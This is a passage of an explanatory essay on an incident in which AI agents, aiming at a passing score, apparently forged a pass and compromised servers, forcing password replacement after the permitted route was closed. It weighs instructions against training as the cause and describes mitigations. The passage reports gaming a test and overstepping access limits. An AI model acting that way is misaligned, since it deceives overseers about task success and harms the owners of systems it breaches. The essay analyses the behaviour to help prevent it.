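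The evidence points to something more than a misunderstanding but less than a secret plan that the agents brought with them. The Hugging Face agents aimed at a passing score, kept aiming at it when the permitted route was closed, and had been trained in a way that rewards high scores. That is a goal in the sense used here, and it was the agents' own, because OpenAI had asked for solutions, not a forged pass. It resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in versions of o3.

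The difference between the two readings hardly matters for Hugging Face, whose engineers had to secure the same servers and replace the same passwords either way. It matters more for preventing similar harm in the future. If bad instructions caused the harm, clearer instructions and more attentive staff should prevent most of it, and the problem should shrink as models get better at understanding what people mean. If training has selected for passing by any means, clear instructions will help less, and a more capable model will find more ways around them.

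Without waiting for an agreed answer, OpenAI has isolated its agents more strictly and Anthropic has cut its tests off from the internet. Both measures limit what a model can do, whatever its goals. But OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model that has learned to stop when it should would also be a better adviser, since it could answer the doctor with "I don't know".
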